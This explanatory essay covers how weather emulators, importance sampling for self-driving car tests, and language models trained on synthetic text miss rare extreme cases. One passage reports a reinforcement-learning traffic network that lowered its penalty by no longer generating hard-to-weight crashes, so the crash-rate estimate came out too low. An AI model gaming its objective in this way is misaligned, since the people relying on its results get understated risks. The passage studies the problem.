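IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has only 50 members. In 3.5 per cent of warm cases, even its highest forecast was below the real temperature, and the huge ensemble covered the vast majority of these cases. Most of this advantage probably comes from the huge ensemble's size, because real values would exceed the highest forecast of even a perfect 50-member ensemble in about 2 per cent of all cases, and so in up to 4 per cent of the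 warm ones.

The extra forecasts help find rare combinations of weather conditions. On 23 August 2023, Kansas City was both very hot and very humid. None of the IFS-ENS forecasts made ten days earlier included that combination, but some of the 7,424 extra forecasts did. Others showed a hotter, drier day, which would be worse for crops and increase the risk of wildfires.

But all 28,050 simulated years start from the weather of a single summer, so they can't show how often such a summer happens, only how much worse that one could have been.

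In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) used ACE2, a climate emulator trained on ERA5, to generate 10,560 years of weather for the United States. From this they tried to estimate the daily rainfall that a place would exceed once in 10,000 years or less often. Engineers need such figures for dams and nuclear power plants.

The shape parameter ξ of the fitted generalized Pareto distribution was negative in 56 per cent of locations, which implies an upper limit to daily rainfall there. Earlier studies generally found positive values. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that those studies may have included too much ordinary rain because they had few extremes, or that ACE2's tail may be lighter than the real one. The difference matters for dam building because, with the same scale at the 1-in-100-year level, the increase in rainfall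 from that level to the 1-in-10,000-year level is 58 per cent larger if ξ is 0.1 than if it is −0.1.

In many places, ACE2 generated heavier rain than any in ERA5's 83-year record for that place, which Paciorek and Cooley find encouraging. But a record for Nevada could be an ordinary storm in Louisiana, so ACE2 may be generating in one place the kind of storm that its training data contain for another (translocation). Any reasonable generator should also exceed an 83-year record in 10,560 simulated years, and it is harder to say by how much. Paciorek and Cooley did not assess whether ACE2 is accurate enough for real use, and they say this is difficult or impossible to assess for the most extreme events. Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic about emulators in general. If a model can't learn the strongest storms from weaker ones, running it for longer does not make up for a short training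 record.

### Adding physics or simulated extremes

One proposed remedy is to make learned models obey physical laws. In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force towards the centre approximately balances the forces due to the storm's rotation and the Earth's:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f is a number that depends on latitude. At 20 degrees north, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre requires the pressure surface to rise about 5.4 metres for each kilometre away from the centre.

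Sun and colleagues found that ERA5's Category 5 storms satisfied this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. The model trained on the full dataset departed from the balance about as badly as the one trained without strong cyclones, yet it forecast the strength of those cyclones far better. Enforcing the balance might make the forecast storms more realistic, but it probably wouldn't have produced the missing Category 5s.

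A developer can also keep part of a physics-based model, as in NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the motion of the atmosphere with learned components. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that NeuralGCM performed comparably to physics-based models overall, but its simulated upper atmosphere responded differently from theirs to a warmer sea surface. The study did not test NeuralGCM on cyclones stronger than those in its training data.

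Another option is to use each kind of model for the part of the forecast it does best. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites a study of the floods in North China in July 2023, in which a learned model supplied the large-scale weather and a regional physics-based model calculated the rain. Forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain were useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the large-scale weather.

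Giving rare storms more weight in training can't help if the training data has none, so Sun and colleagues favour adding storms from physics-based simulations. Rare-event sampling makes this practical by repeatedly copying the simulations that are heading towards an extreme and dropping the others. A fast learned model could help choose which simulations to copy, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) develops this idea. If the simulations are suitably weighted, the method can also estimate how often the extreme occurs.

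In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created an extreme storm from a real one. They searched for small changes to a weather model's starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would make the simulated storm turn towards the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method is useful for testing models and could supply training data, but it doesn't estimate how likely the storm is, and it can also produce a storm that depends on errors in the weather model.

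Researchers have already trained machine-learning models on long physics-based simulations, with mixed results for extremes. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) reports that the emulator HiRO-ACEv2 closely matched the rain and wind of a simulation with 3-kilometre resolution up to the 99.9999th percentile, using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. That percentile is less extreme than it looks, because about 57 million squares of that size cover the Earth's surface. If the percentile is taken over all of them together, a single global snapshot has more than 50 values beyond it. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, 2026) reports that another emulator reproduced its parent model's long-term climate but did less well on the rarest and heaviest rain. Even a perfect emulator would reproduce any errors that the physics-based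 model makes about extremes.

### Newer models and record-breaking weather

Recent studies disagree about how well machine-learning models forecast record-breaking weather. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in *Science Advances* found that three such models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind would break local records, and by how much. The errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better.

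Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that this could happen even if the models had no trouble extrapolating. Each of the three models gives a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and such a forecast looks too low if researchers examine only days that turned out to be extreme. Suppose forecasts vary around 30 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and real temperatures vary around the forecasts with a standard deviation of 2. The forecasts are right on average, but they are about 3 degrees too low on days that reach 40 degrees and about 4 degrees too low on days that reach 43.

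This objection does not explain the result of the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues also tested only storms that became extreme, but the model trained on the full dataset did far better on the same storms.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the weather of 2022, including days without records so that false alarms counted. The learned ensembles beat IFS-ENS on heat and cold records at almost every margin and forecast length. Their advantage on wind shrank for longer forecasts and for records broken by wider margins. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that learned ensembles missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's model. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that single forecasts remain weaker on extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead, largely because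 they smooth out the peaks.

These are good results for forecasting, but a local record is a weak test of extrapolation. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records separately for each place and calendar month, so a record January day in Madrid counts even if it would be ordinary in April. After 43 years of history, a given place and month has about a 1 in 44 chance of setting a new record the next year, even in a stable climate. A model can forecast many such records by drawing on other seasons or places.

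Cyclones are a harder case, and newer models have improved more at forecasting their location than their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, a learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, forecast location better than IFS-ENS for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN's peak winds were too weak for much of the forecast, while those of IFS-ENS stayed within 10 per cent of the reference data on average. FGN did preserve the link between low pressure and strong wind, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Because its training data included strong cyclones, these results do not show whether it could produce a storm stronger than any in that data.

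## Generated traffic for testing self-driving cars

Crashes are too rare for a developer to measure their rate quickly on the road. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that average American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to cover about 1.6 million miles without a crash to support a claim that it crashes no more often than they do. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, give a human rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, which appears to count only fatal crashes. Showing that a car matches that rate would take 200 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 316 million if there is one.

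Waymo's robotaxis have now driven such distances, more than 200 million miles according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But they drove those miles on many versions of the software, and a new version can introduce a fault. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall notice from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, covers only software released on or after 20 August 2025 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). If the fault was new in that release, the miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed it.

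### Importance sampling

Testing a self-driving car in simulation endangers no one, but if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, crashes are still rare and nearly all the miles are uneventful. A tester can save time by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic and then correcting the results for the higher frequency.

Let x stand for everything that happens around the car during one test. Let p(x) be the probability of x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the generated traffic. The tester runs n tests drawn from q and calculates

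estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. If an encounter has a probability of 1 in a million in real traffic and 1 in 100 in the generated traffic, each failure it causes counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

The method works because q cancels out. An encounter x is generated with probability q(x) and contributes p(x)/q(x) if the car fails, so it contributes p(x) on average, as it should. But if q(x) is zero, the encounter is never generated, and its p(x) is missing from the total. The coverage condition is therefore that the generator must give a probability above zero to every encounter that can happen in reality and make the car fail.

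Suppose a car has two types of failure, each with a probability of 5 in a million per trip, so the true failure rate is 10 in a million. The generator can produce only the first type, and does so in half of all tests. Each failure therefore has a weight of 0.000005/0.5, or 10 in a million. After 100 tests with 50 failures, the estimate is 5 in a million, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 6. After 10,000 tests with 5,000 failures, the estimate is still 5 in a million, and the interval is from 4.9 to 5.1. More tests make the tester more confident in an estimate that is half the true rate, and the tester cannot detect the error from the results.

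Giving every encounter some tiny probability satisfies the coverage condition, but that may not be enough. Arief and colleagues prove this for a case in which a single number from the standard normal distribution describes the traffic. If the car fails when the number is above 4.42 or below −4.42, there are again two failures, each with a probability of about 5 in a million. The tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.42 instead of 0, so about half the tests produce the first failure. The second comes up about once in 2 billion billion tests, and its weight of more than 5 trillion keeps the estimate correct on average. In any realistic number of tests it never comes up, and the estimate is half the true rate with a small apparent error.

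The error can be much larger if the tests miss the more likely failure. For example, if the car also failed at anything below −4, the same tests would give about a seventh of the true rate.

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound instead. Their program treats an encounter as safe only if it is milder in every respect than one the car has already handled, and counts all others as possible failures. The bound may be far too high, but it shouldn't be too low, provided that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That assumption is reasonable for a car that cuts in, since a test car that can't avoid a collision when the gap is ten metres probably can't when it is five. It is less reasonable for faults in perception, because a camera that works in daylight and under street lamps may still fail at dusk.

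### Searching for failures

Failures have to be found before a generator can cover them. One way to find them is adaptive search, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. Adaptive stress testing, for example, trains a program to control the car's surroundings to make the car fail. In the cross-entropy method, the tester starts with ordinary traffic, picks out the most dangerous tests, shifts the sampling distribution q towards them and repeats.

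Multilevel splitting can also estimate a rate. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, much like the method that copies simulated storms heading towards an extreme. The program might first estimate how often another car comes within ten metres, then how often those encounters close to five metres, and so on down to contact. If there are six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the crash has a probability of 1 in a million. A thousand tests per stage might be enough to estimate that probability, whereas ordinary simulation would need tens of millions of tests.

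These methods depend on near misses to guide the search. If most of the closest encounters at one stage involve cars cutting in, the next stage will consist mostly of those, and the search can lose crashes that begin in other ways. A search that measures danger by the distance to other cars will also not move towards failures that involve no other car, such as driving into deep water. Arief and colleagues warn that both the cross-entropy method and splitting can therefore underestimate the failure rate without any sign of trouble.

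### Background cars trained to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues used a neural network to choose q. They first built a traffic simulator from the University of Michigan's recordings of real drivers. Ten times a second, the simulator gives each background car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. These probabilities are p. The weight of a test is the product of the ratios p/q over all its moments. If the network raises the probability of sharp braking at some moment from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and the car does brake sharply, the test's weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

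The network learned by reinforcement learning, trial and error with rewards for good results. This is difficult when crashes are rare, because at most moments nothing the other cars do could cause one, and the random variation from those moments obscures the useful information. The researchers' solution, dense reinforcement learning, deletes these moments from the training data and joins the ones that remain.

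The first test of the method was a search for crashes. The network controlled the eight cars nearest to the test car and received a reward for every crash. The method removed 99.3 per cent of all moments, and the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. In one crash, one car cut in ahead of the test car while two others closed in from behind. Real drivers rarely cooperate like this, so the search is useful for probing but cannot be used to estimate the real crash rate.

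To estimate the rate, Feng and colleagues gave the network much less control. It could influence only one car at a time, the one best placed to cause a crash, and it set only the probability that this car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. That probability stayed between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, so neither the dangerous manoeuvre nor the alternatives became impossible. The reward function penalised crashes with large weights, because a few such crashes can make an estimate erratic.

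A network can also avoid this penalty by never generating such crashes. When the network generated its own training data, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues explain that this kind of training can lead a network to stop generating the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule, under which the chosen car made the dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time. Crashes that the network had stopped generating could still appear in this data.

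Feng and colleagues needed about 2,100 times fewer tests with the trained background cars than with ordinary simulation. They wanted a 90 per cent confidence interval of no more than 30 per cent either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary simulation. A simulated car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million tests, so ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests, compared with 91,000 with the trained cars. The researchers also drove a real car around two test tracks among virtual traffic, where 156 and 117 tests were enough. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many. However, they used a simplified model of how people drive for the track tests.

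They checked the highway estimate against 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The crash rates, the shares of different crash types and the speeds at impact all agreed. The trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program that it had not been trained against. This is better evidence than most generators have, but the reported rate implies that the 234 million ordinary tests included only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate from those tests is uncertain by about 27 per cent either way. A type that makes up 3 per cent of all crashes would be absent from a set of 37 about a third of the time, so the comparison could easily miss the loss of such a type.

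The check also compares one simulator with another, so it shows that the trained traffic gives the same answer as the ordinary simulated traffic, but not whether cars crash as often in that simulated traffic as in real traffic. Feng and colleagues say they mainly covered moving objects and the shape of the road, two of the six layers engineers use to describe a driving scene, and left out others such as weather. On the test tracks, the car received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests could not include crashes caused by its cameras missing one of them.

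### Driving world models

A world model generates the next moment of a scene from the previous moments and the actions taken, and a driving world model generates what the car's sensors would record. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

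Engineers can change the weather or time of day in an existing scene, or request an entirely new one, by describing what they want in words. They can set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also take a recorded drive and change what the Waymo car does, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The model can convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a truck blocking the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

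This addresses a limit of most generators described so far, which learn only from records of what they generate. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data can't go far beyond what its cars have encountered, while Genie 3 has learned from videos of many other things. The generated scenes also respond to the car. In a replayed recording, the other drivers carry on as before even if the car brakes or swerves, so the tester can't find out how they would have reacted.

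NVIDIA makes a similar case for its model OmniDreams, built on a general world model called Cosmos. OmniDreams can show a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight, and NVIDIA says this widens the coverage of rare events.

Waymo claims that its model can generate virtually any scene and that it creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. The announcement supports these claims with videos, but gives no figures on how closely the generated sensor data match real recordings, or on whether the driving software brakes and steers in a generated scene as it did in the real one. It also doesn't compare simulated crashes with real ones. Waymo relies so heavily on simulation that it has probably made such comparisons internally, but outsiders can't judge from the announcement how far to trust the model's results.

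### Unrealistic, misweighted and missing scenes

A generated scene may be unrealistic. An elephant could look right on camera but return the wrong lidar signal, since Waymo's cars have probably collected few lidar readings of elephants. The car might then fail because of a flaw in the scene, or pass and still fail with a real elephant. Such errors make probing less reliable, and they also distort rate estimation because the share of failures will be wrong. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations. It says that converted dashcam videos are the most realistic because they start from real footage, but their lidar data are still generated.

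A generated scene can also be realistic but appear with the wrong frequency. This damages only estimates of how often events happen, but world models make the error hard to correct. In the Michigan study, a program could calculate p and q at every moment. When an engineer asks a world model for a flooded road, nobody knows q, the probability that the model generates the resulting scene, or p, the probability of that exact scene in the real world.

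The tester can solve part of this problem by taking the frequency of the event from road data. Suppose cars meet a flooded lane on a fast road once in a million miles, and the software drives into the water in 20 of 100 generated floods. The estimated failure rate is 0.2 per million miles. This estimate is right only if the generated floods are as hard to recognise as real ones. If real floods are usually shallower and harder to see, and the car would drive into 60 per cent of them, the true rate is 0.6 per million miles, three times the estimate.

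The most serious error in both kinds of test is leaving out a scene because nobody thought to request it. Probing will miss any failure in that scene, and a rate estimate will not count it, as in the example of the two failure types. A world model trained on a vast range of videos can depict many more scenes than a simulator trained on road data, but engineers still have to choose which ones to generate.

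Waymo's flood recall shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which error occurred. In February 2026, Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. Waymo has not said whether it had simulated floods on faster roads. If it hadn't, engineers had missed the rare combination of a flood and a fast road, though the model could probably depict each separately. If it had, the generated water may have been too easy to recognise, or the tests may have counted slowing down as a pass.

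Other failures involved scenes that were easy to think of and that Waymo could probably generate. In June 2026, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirmed a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles. Waymo issued two more recalls on a single day in November. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in such lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Three months earlier, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of what its software must understand.

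### Generated scenes alongside road data

Developers present generated scenes as a supplement to road driving, and they have a strong case when the goal is to probe for failures. Nobody can safely arrange for a lorry to cut across three lanes in front of a robotaxi, and a team that waited for it to happen would see it too rarely to learn much. In simulation, the team can vary the speed and distance and repeat the test on every new version of the software. It can also test the software in simulated snow before the company launches in a snowy city. If the car fails in a generated scene, engineers still have to confirm that the scene is realistic.

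Road data are still necessary for finding what the engineers left out. Waymo discovered the school bus fault by monitoring its cars in service. It also runs an automated critic that looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo bases its public claims about crash rates on road data. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites Waymo's figure that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million miles of driving.

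Waymo could use those road miles to test its simulations. Before opening in a new city, it could publish a forecast of how often its cars will brake hard or have minor collisions there, then compare it with the record after the first few million miles. These events are common enough that the comparison could reveal a large error within months. Fatal crashes are too rare to check that quickly, so an accurate forecast of hard braking would still leave the rate of the worst crashes uncertain.

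## Language models trained on text written by language models

Developers often use language models to write training text for other language models, such as practice questions with worked answers. They also collect text from the web, and models have written a growing share of it. A language model can write about things that a developer's own records lack. But the text it generates can omit rare content that the model learned, and more can disappear each time a new model is trained on such text.

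### Temperature and truncation

A language model computes a score z for every possible next token and makes each token's probability proportional to e^z. Developers often divide the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This changes a token's probability from p to a value proportional to p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the more likely tokens.

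If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 99 per cent and 1 per cent, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers the rare token's probability to about 0.14 per cent, so it appears about seven times less often. A token that started at 1 in 10,000 would appear about 50 times less often. The effect is smaller when no single token is much more likely than the rest. If nine tokens share the other 99 per cent equally, the 1 per cent token falls only to 0.36 per cent. But the reductions multiply over a passage, so a passage that needs three rare tokens like the one in the first example becomes about 360 times rarer.

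Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p set to 0.9, a token with a probability of 99 per cent fills the set by itself, so no other token can appear. If truncation removes 5 per cent of the probability at each step, the program can no longer produce 64 per cent of the 20-token passages the model would otherwise write.

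*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls these effects tail narrowing and tail cutting. In ordinary text, the probability of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to i^(−β), and sampling at a temperature of τ replaces β with β/τ. (The paper states that temperatures above 1 narrow the tail, but its formula implies that temperatures below 1 do.) If β is 1.5, the most common word is about 32,000 times as likely as the 1,000th at a temperature of 1, and 2.7 million times as likely at 0.7.

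A tester can correct for temperature by recording each token's probability before and after the temperature is applied and weighting the results, as in importance sampling. This does not work for truncation, because a passage that is never sampled cannot be reweighted. Even a perfect correction only recovers the model's own frequencies, which may differ from real-world frequencies.

### Narrowing after preference training

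Most chat models also go through preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that people tend to prefer answers the model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more preferences does not remove this typicality bias, because the bias is in people's choices.

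People's bias towards typical answers has much the same effect as a low temperature. Preference training commonly maximises a reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The optimal model then gives an answer y a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(r(y)/b), where p(y) is the answer's original probability and r(y) is its reward. If the bias adds a · ln p(y) to the reward, the new probability among equally good answers is proportional to p(y)^(1 + a/b). When a/b is 0.43, this is equivalent to applying a temperature of 0.7 to whole answers. The narrowing is now part of the model, so it remains even if the developer samples at a temperature of 1.

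Experiments also suggest that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety, while direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. This would matter more if a developer wanted the model to write a thousand different customer complaints than it does in a factual test, where a question may have only one good answer.

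*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. A model with too much variety may produce rare content more often than it occurs in reality, which helps with probing but makes rate estimates wrong.

Developers can get more variety from a model whose output has narrowed by using verbalized sampling. For example, a developer asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than a single joke, and a program then draws one from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for collecting training data because it requires no retraining. The probabilities help spread out the draws, but the model writes them itself, and nothing ensures that they match how often such text occurs in the world. A list of five is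 also unlikely to include a 1-in-10,000 case unless the developer asks for unusual ones.

Other remedies change how the model is trained. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid answers, and DivPO, which selects answers that are good but rare. Both methods require the rare answers to be available already.

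### Training on the previous model's output

If a model is trained on a narrowed corpus and then generates the corpus for the next model, the losses can build up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought this problem to wide attention under the name "model collapse". Models in early collapse lose information about the tail of the original data. By late collapse, their output has little resemblance to that data and usually much less variety.

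Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error:

- Statistical approximation error comes from learning from a finite sample, which may lack rare items by chance.
- Functional expressivity error comes from a model that cannot represent the true distribution. The light tails of a network fed with normal noise are an example.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

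Random sampling alone is enough to remove rare content. Suppose a fact appears once in a corpus, and a model learns every frequency in it perfectly. When the model writes a new corpus of the same size, the fact appears once on average, but the actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that the fact does not appear at all is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. If each corpus replaces the last, no later model can recover a fact that has been lost.

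If the new corpus contains the fact k times, each of the k copies can have copies of its own in the next corpus, and the fact is lost only when all k lines have died out. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

q(n + 1) = e^(q(n) − 1),

where q(n) is the chance that the fact has gone after n generations. Starting from q(1) = 0.37, this gives 53 per cent after two generations, 63 per cent after three and 84 per cent after ten. The size of the corpus makes no difference, as long as the fact appears once in the first one.

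The expected number of appearances stays at one in every generation. The fact survives ten generations in 16 per cent of runs, and in those it appears about six times on average. Averaging over many runs would therefore give the right frequency, but a developer has only one run, and most runs lose the fact.

Sampling at a low temperature removes rare content even when the corpus is unlimited. If every generation samples at a temperature of 0.7, the token that began at 1 per cent falls to 0.14 per cent after one generation, about 1 in 12,000 after two, and about 1 in 660,000 after three. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) models repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and likewise finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

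Shumailov and colleagues tested their theory on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had each model write the 64 tokens following each block. They then trained the next model on this generated text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average logarithmic loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

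Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues reported that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained only on generated text. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly. All the models still learned something about the articles, but the text they generated became much worse. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

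Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned a very high probability, but also more passages that the first model would hardly ever have produced. These passages were errors, so a tester who measured only the share of unusual text might find plenty of it even though the real rare content had disappeared.

The models wrote their text with a five-way beam search, which keeps only the five most probable continuations at each step. This excludes most rare text from the start, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from finite samples. Discouraging repetition did not help, and roughly doubled perplexity compared with the original setting.

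### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real developers don't throw away their old data. They compared models trained from scratch on only the latest generated corpus with models trained from scratch on the original corpus and all the generated ones. Their main dataset was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The table shows the average logarithmic loss per token on stories held back from the original data.

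| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Accumulation prevented the rise in average loss, which instead fell slightly. The fall may be because later models trained for longer, since each made one pass through a larger dataset. A larger dataset alone did not prevent the rise. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data with a generated corpus as large as the accumulated one, the smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

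The result at a temperature of 0.3 shows that average loss is a poor measure of whether rare content survives. At that temperature, the token with a probability of 1 per cent appears about once in 4.5 million draws. The three generated corpora would contain almost none of these rare choices, so the share of such choices in the accumulated data would fall to about a quarter of its original value. Yet the fourth model's average loss was 1.75, lower than the first model's 1.82.

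Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input variables. With T records per generation and random noise of variance σ² in the answers, the expected error of the n-th model is

- σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n if new data replace the old;
- σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate.

The first expression grows without limit. The sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error is never more than 64 per cent above that of the first model. The sum stays bounded because the noise from the i-th generation affects only 1/i of the data, and squaring the error turns that into 1/i².

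The proof assumes that each generation has the same inputs as the first, with new answers, so an unusual case in the original data also appears in every later dataset. A language model generates the whole text and can leave that case out. The theorem therefore shows that errors in the answers stay limited, but does not cover whether rare cases survive.

Their experiment with images provides some evidence about this. They trained a series of VAEs on photographs of faces, keeping all the earlier data. The test error rose much more slowly than when they replaced the data, but the generated faces became less varied. These still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The same model could accurately rebuild a real photograph of someone wearing glasses or a hat, so it could still represent these details but had stopped generating them,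 or at least generated them much less often.

### Average risk and tail risk

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Under three of them, models collapse when their average loss on real data, also called population risk, rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under the other five, models collapse when variety shrinks to nothing, extra data become less useful, whole clusters of real data disappear or merge, the tail of the distribution disappears, or models begin to produce things unlike any real data.

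Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment with generated faces, the usual error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

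Schaeffer and colleagues also find a mismatch in the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who proved that if each normal distribution in a series is fitted to samples from the previous one, the distributions move ever further from the original. The variance shrinks to zero, so the tail disappears. But the distance grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tail is lost.

For safety, the most useful distinction is between population risk, the average loss over all cases, and tail risk, the average loss on rare cases alone. Because rare cases have so little weight in population risk, a small improvement on ordinary cases can hide a large rise in tail risk.

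Schaeffer and colleagues argue that total collapse, in which only one item remains, is too slow to worry about. If models only copy frequencies from one finite sample to the next, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of variety. With the amount of text on the web, developers could train trillions of models first. But under the same assumption, a fact that appears once in the corpus has a 63 per cent chance of disappearing within three generations, however large the corpus is.

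They forecast that average loss will not rise catastrophically as long as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, but that some of the rare content in the real data will be lost. They do not know how much will be lost or how quickly, and note that researchers had not yet worked out how replacing or accumulating data affects measures other than average loss.

Developers do not disclose enough for outsiders to estimate how synthetic text affects rare content. Meta reported training its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, but those totals do not show how much of the text came from models. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day, compared with about 100 trillion by people. That is about 0.1 per cent of the total, but most words never reach a training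 corpus, so the share in training data could be much higher or lower. Outsiders would need to know that share, how the developer sampled and filtered the synthetic text, and how many times the models were trained on each real document.

### Scaling laws for a missing tail

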